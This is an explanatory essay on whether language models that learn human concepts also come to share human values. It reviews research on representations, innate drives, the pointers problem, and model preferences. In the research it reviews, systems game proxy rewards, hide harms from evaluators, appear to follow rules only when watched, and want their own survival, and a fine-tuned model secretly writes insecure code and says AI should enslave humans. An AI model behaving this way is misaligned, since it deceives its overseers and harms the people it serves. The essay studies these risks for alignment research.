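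If Millidge is right, a language model gets its value concepts from much the same source as people do. Millidge also cites the match between brains and language models. That match is weaker support than it may have seemed in 2023, but the argument about culture doesn't need it. Millidge doesn't think the concepts are enough. Better models should acquire them more or less automatically, but it is uncertain whether reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its outputs, makes the system pursue those concepts, and whether the system would keep pursuing them under pressure.

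Readers of Millidge's account objected that the drive for social status is innate too and doesn't go away when people are comfortable. One added that the values people put into words may be the ones that spread well, which aren't always the ones they care about most.

Developers may not need to give a system all human values. It might be enough for the system to be honest and follow instructions safely. Honesty is a human concept too, but the system's concept of it may not have to match ours exactly, since two accountants with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be good accountants.

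But the margin for error depends on how many plans the system considers. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is harmful but counts as honest by the system's slightly mistaken concept. A system that considers ten plans has a 0.01% chance of finding one. A system that considers a million will find about ten, and if those plans also look best for its goal, it will choose one of them.

### Do humanlike representations make values easier to learn?

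Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested a more specific part of the optimistic case. If a household robot is penalized for stealing candy, it should learn to avoid other kinds of theft without having to try each one. Whether it does depends on which actions it represents as similar.

The simplest version of the calculation has one past action and one new one:

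predicted score of new action = similarity of the two actions × score of past action

Say that stealing candy scored −2. If the robot gives shoplifting a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy, it predicts −1.6 and avoids it. If it gives them a similarity of 0.1, it predicts −0.2 and may well try. With many past actions, the formula becomes

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the past scores, K holds the similarities among the past actions, and K* holds the similarities between past and new actions.

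The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also took similarities between the actions from a range of language models and gave each set to a simple learning program. The program repeatedly chose from a list of ten actions and received the human morality rating of its choice, plus some noise. It had 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

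The more closely a language model's similarities between actions matched people's, the more moral actions the program chose and the fewer choices it made that people had rated below 50 out of 100, both while it was learning and afterwards. Errors in the similarities between old and new actions hurt the program's performance more than errors in the similarities among old actions. In simulations with artificial scores, a program that used similarities too far from the true ones did worse than one that ignored similarities.

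The results mostly held when people rated the actions on ten qualities, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, where a closer match to people gave no significant advantage on new actions. As a check, the researchers also rewarded the program for choosing actions with longer descriptions. Humanlike similarities did not work best for that task, so they aren't better for every task.

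Wynn and colleagues call humanlike representations "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values. The evidence from complete language models is much weaker. When nine of them played the game themselves, how closely a model matched human similarity judgments correlated at only 0.10 with its average score and −0.16 with its number of immoral choices. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little variation to explain. All the raters were English speakers in the United States.

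The experiment is evidence about knowledge and human categories, but it can't be evidence about preference, because the researchers supplied the preference when they decided to reward moral actions. In the formula, reversing the sign of every score in y reverses the sign of every prediction. The same humanlike similarities would therefore have helped the program just as much if the researchers had rewarded it for immoral actions, just as understanding honesty helps the trickster.

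The program also learned a single score for each action, which leaves out how values relate to one another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticizes inverse reinforcement learning for the same reason. This method infers what people want from what they do and usually represents the result as one number per outcome. A parent may value a job because it pays for the children's education. A system that learned only the job's high score wouldn't predict that a scholarship could make the job less important.

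### Do values need innate drives?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward system, thinks that human kindness depends on drives that text prediction does not supply. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he proposes that people have an innate "Approval Reward" that makes them feel good when a friend is pleased with them. The feeling carries over to when they only imagine the friend's approval, and over time this produces pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching.

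Ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't have this effect, according to Byrnes. If a programmer presses a reward button whenever they see a robot follow a rule, the robot will learn to be *seen* following rules. In people, the reward responds to their own thoughts and plans as well as to what others can observe. This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes describes the brain circuit behind it as a sketch. But it would explain how someone can have the concept of honesty without caring about being honest, since the concept and the reward come from different parts of the brain.

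Current language models often behave as if they had something like Approval Reward, and Byrnes attributes this to imitation. When people predict what someone else will say, they predict sounds, but speaking requires commands to the larynx, so predicting a sentence doesn't make them say it. In a language model, the predicted next token becomes the output. A model that accurately predicts what considerate people would say can therefore produce considerate text without having a drive like Approval Reward. This difference between brains and language models is large and would remain even if both learned by predicting words.

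Researchers disagree about whether the imitated kindness will last as models become more capable, and Byrnes's 2025 essay doesn't take a side. Byrnes is more pessimistic about later systems in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), which argues that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. To found new sciences on its own, a system would have to search for whatever actions achieve its goals, and that search would disregard anything the goals leave out. For example, a system with the goal of making people happy might drug them.

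Commenters replied that a system built on human text might keep humanlike aims as it became more goal-directed. They suggested that a model able to imitate how people make discoveries might also imitate their social instincts. Byrnes answered that models can imitate a person before and after a month of study, but not the learning in between. The line between imitation and goal-seeking is already less clear than his answer suggests, because developers now add a growing amount of reinforcement learning to models first trained to predict text.

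Perhaps developers could build social drives into an AI system directly. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes some of the difficulties. A system that only wanted people to feel good might restrain everyone and give them heroin, so it would also need something like pride in respecting other people's wishes. It might sympathize with teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with people. And if human honesty depends partly on a small chance of being caught, a system far more powerful than the people around it may not be honest.

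The phrase "sharing human values" is also ambiguous. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* points out that evolution made people look after themselves and their relatives. People cooperate when it suits both sides, which makes them allies, but they aren't aligned in the sense of wanting the same outcome. An employee may like the company and still leave if it stops paying. An AI system with a faithful copy of human motives might want its own status and survival. Developers presumably want a system that cares about people's interests without having rival interests of its own.

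### Pointing a system at a concept

Even if a model has a usable concept of human welfare, someone still has to make that concept the model's target. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem and argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is harder than getting the model to learn human values.

People care about things they can't observe. A mother wants her son to be safe, not just to believe that he is. His safety is a latent variable, which she infers from evidence such as phone calls. Her values are a function of that variable, but her choices and answers reveal only her estimate of it.

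Suppose that an AI system shows people pictures of two possible futures and asks them to score each one. The first contains a massacre that none of the pictures show. These numbers are invented:

| Future | Score people give from the pictures | Score they would give if they knew everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden massacre | 10 | −100 |
| No massacre | 9 | 9 |

A system that aims for the highest score from the pictures chooses the massacre. If people had also given low scores to pictures of mass graves, the system might only have learned to keep massacres out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences.

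Brain recordings don't solve this problem either. At best, a recording of the mother's brain shows that she *believes* her son is safe, and a system that aimed to produce that brain state could do so with a forged message.

The system could aim at the latent variable itself, but the variable belongs to a person's model of the world, and the system's model may have nothing that corresponds to it. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. There are no ghosts, so it isn't clear what a system should do to help. Trees are an easier case, because even a very different mind would notice that examining one tree reveals something about other trees.

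Shared concepts would help with one part of the pointers problem, because the system would be more likely to have something that corresponds to what developers want. Developers would still have to find it, and *Alignment By Default* acknowledges that they don't know what kind of thing they are looking for. They would then have to train the system to pursue it, and rewarding the right outcome may still produce a system that pursues something else. A good representation of what developers want could also make matters worse, since a system that wanted something different would need that representation to pass their tests.

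### Do the brain studies matter for alignment?

Alignment researchers have argued on their forums about whether studies of brain fit are relevant to this question. In one exchange, a participant offered several such studies as a way to measure how closely a model's representations match people's. Another replied that the studies showed only that language models can be used to predict brain activity to some extent. To be persuaded, the second participant wanted evidence that a model represents a particular concept very well and that the concept matters for alignment. They would also have been interested in a fit good enough to reconstruct the brain's states from the model's, or the reverse, without losing any function.

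The first participant agreed that the studies were mainly examples of a method, and mentioned research on emotions and plans for similar work on moral reasoning as more relevant. The sceptic seems right about the existing evidence. Encoding models are far from good enough to replace one system's states with the other's. Zhou and colleagues also found some of GPT-2 XL's worst predictions in emotional passages, which are more closely related to values than most of what the studies measure.

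In another exchange, a reader asked whether the similarity between language models and brains should reassure people who fear that a future AI could have random values. The reply was that a system could represent human values without being motivated to pursue them, and could also represent many other things. The reader answered that the outcome still wouldn't be random, since a system with human concepts would be more likely to end up with some goals than with others.

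That is a reasonable point, and it would give brain studies some indirect relevance to preference. But it's only mildly reassuring, because revenge, domination and cruelty are human concepts too, and people have written about them at length.

### What models choose and how they behave

Tests of preference and conduct don't need brain data. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving some money or saving a life. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain all the choices. In their method, each outcome has an average score μ and some spread σ, and the probability that a model chooses A over B is

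P(A over B) = Φ[(μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If A's average is one point higher and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

A single set of scores explained the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones, which suggests that the more capable models had more consistent preferences. Most people would not endorse some of those preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

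This study bears more directly on the claim about preference than on the other three. It suggests that a model can have consistent preferences without sharing ours. But the researchers made the models choose, so small biases in a model with no real preference could look like values. A model's answers about imaginary trades may also be a poor guide to what it does when carrying out a task.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics or politics. Yet when the researchers asked the resulting model a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The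 original model gave no such answers.

In a second version of the experiment, the code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The broad change in behaviour didn't appear, so it seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not only on the flawed code. A natural explanation is that the model already represented the kind of person who would secretly sabotage a user's code, and that the training made it behave more like that person in general.

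Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified a feature inside a model with the same problem that was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also restored most of the model's earlier conduct.

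These experiments are fairly good evidence that models have human categories of good and bad character, and that these categories affect how models behave. They also give reason to doubt that models will behave reliably, because the effects of a narrow change in training spread to conversations about everything else. Shared concepts may have allowed the bad behaviour to spread. A model with no general concept of a malicious person might have learned only to write insecure code.

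In a position paper, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) think that models are easy to misalign because developers add values after a model has acquired its main abilities. They propose "model raising", in which values would be part of the training text from the start. Developers would rewrite some of the text in the first person, as if it were the model's own experience, and add simulated social interactions. This might make good conduct harder to remove. But a model could learn to predict how a well-brought-up character would act without sharing its preferences, so developers would still need to test what the model does when predicting the character and sharing its preferences would lead to different actions.
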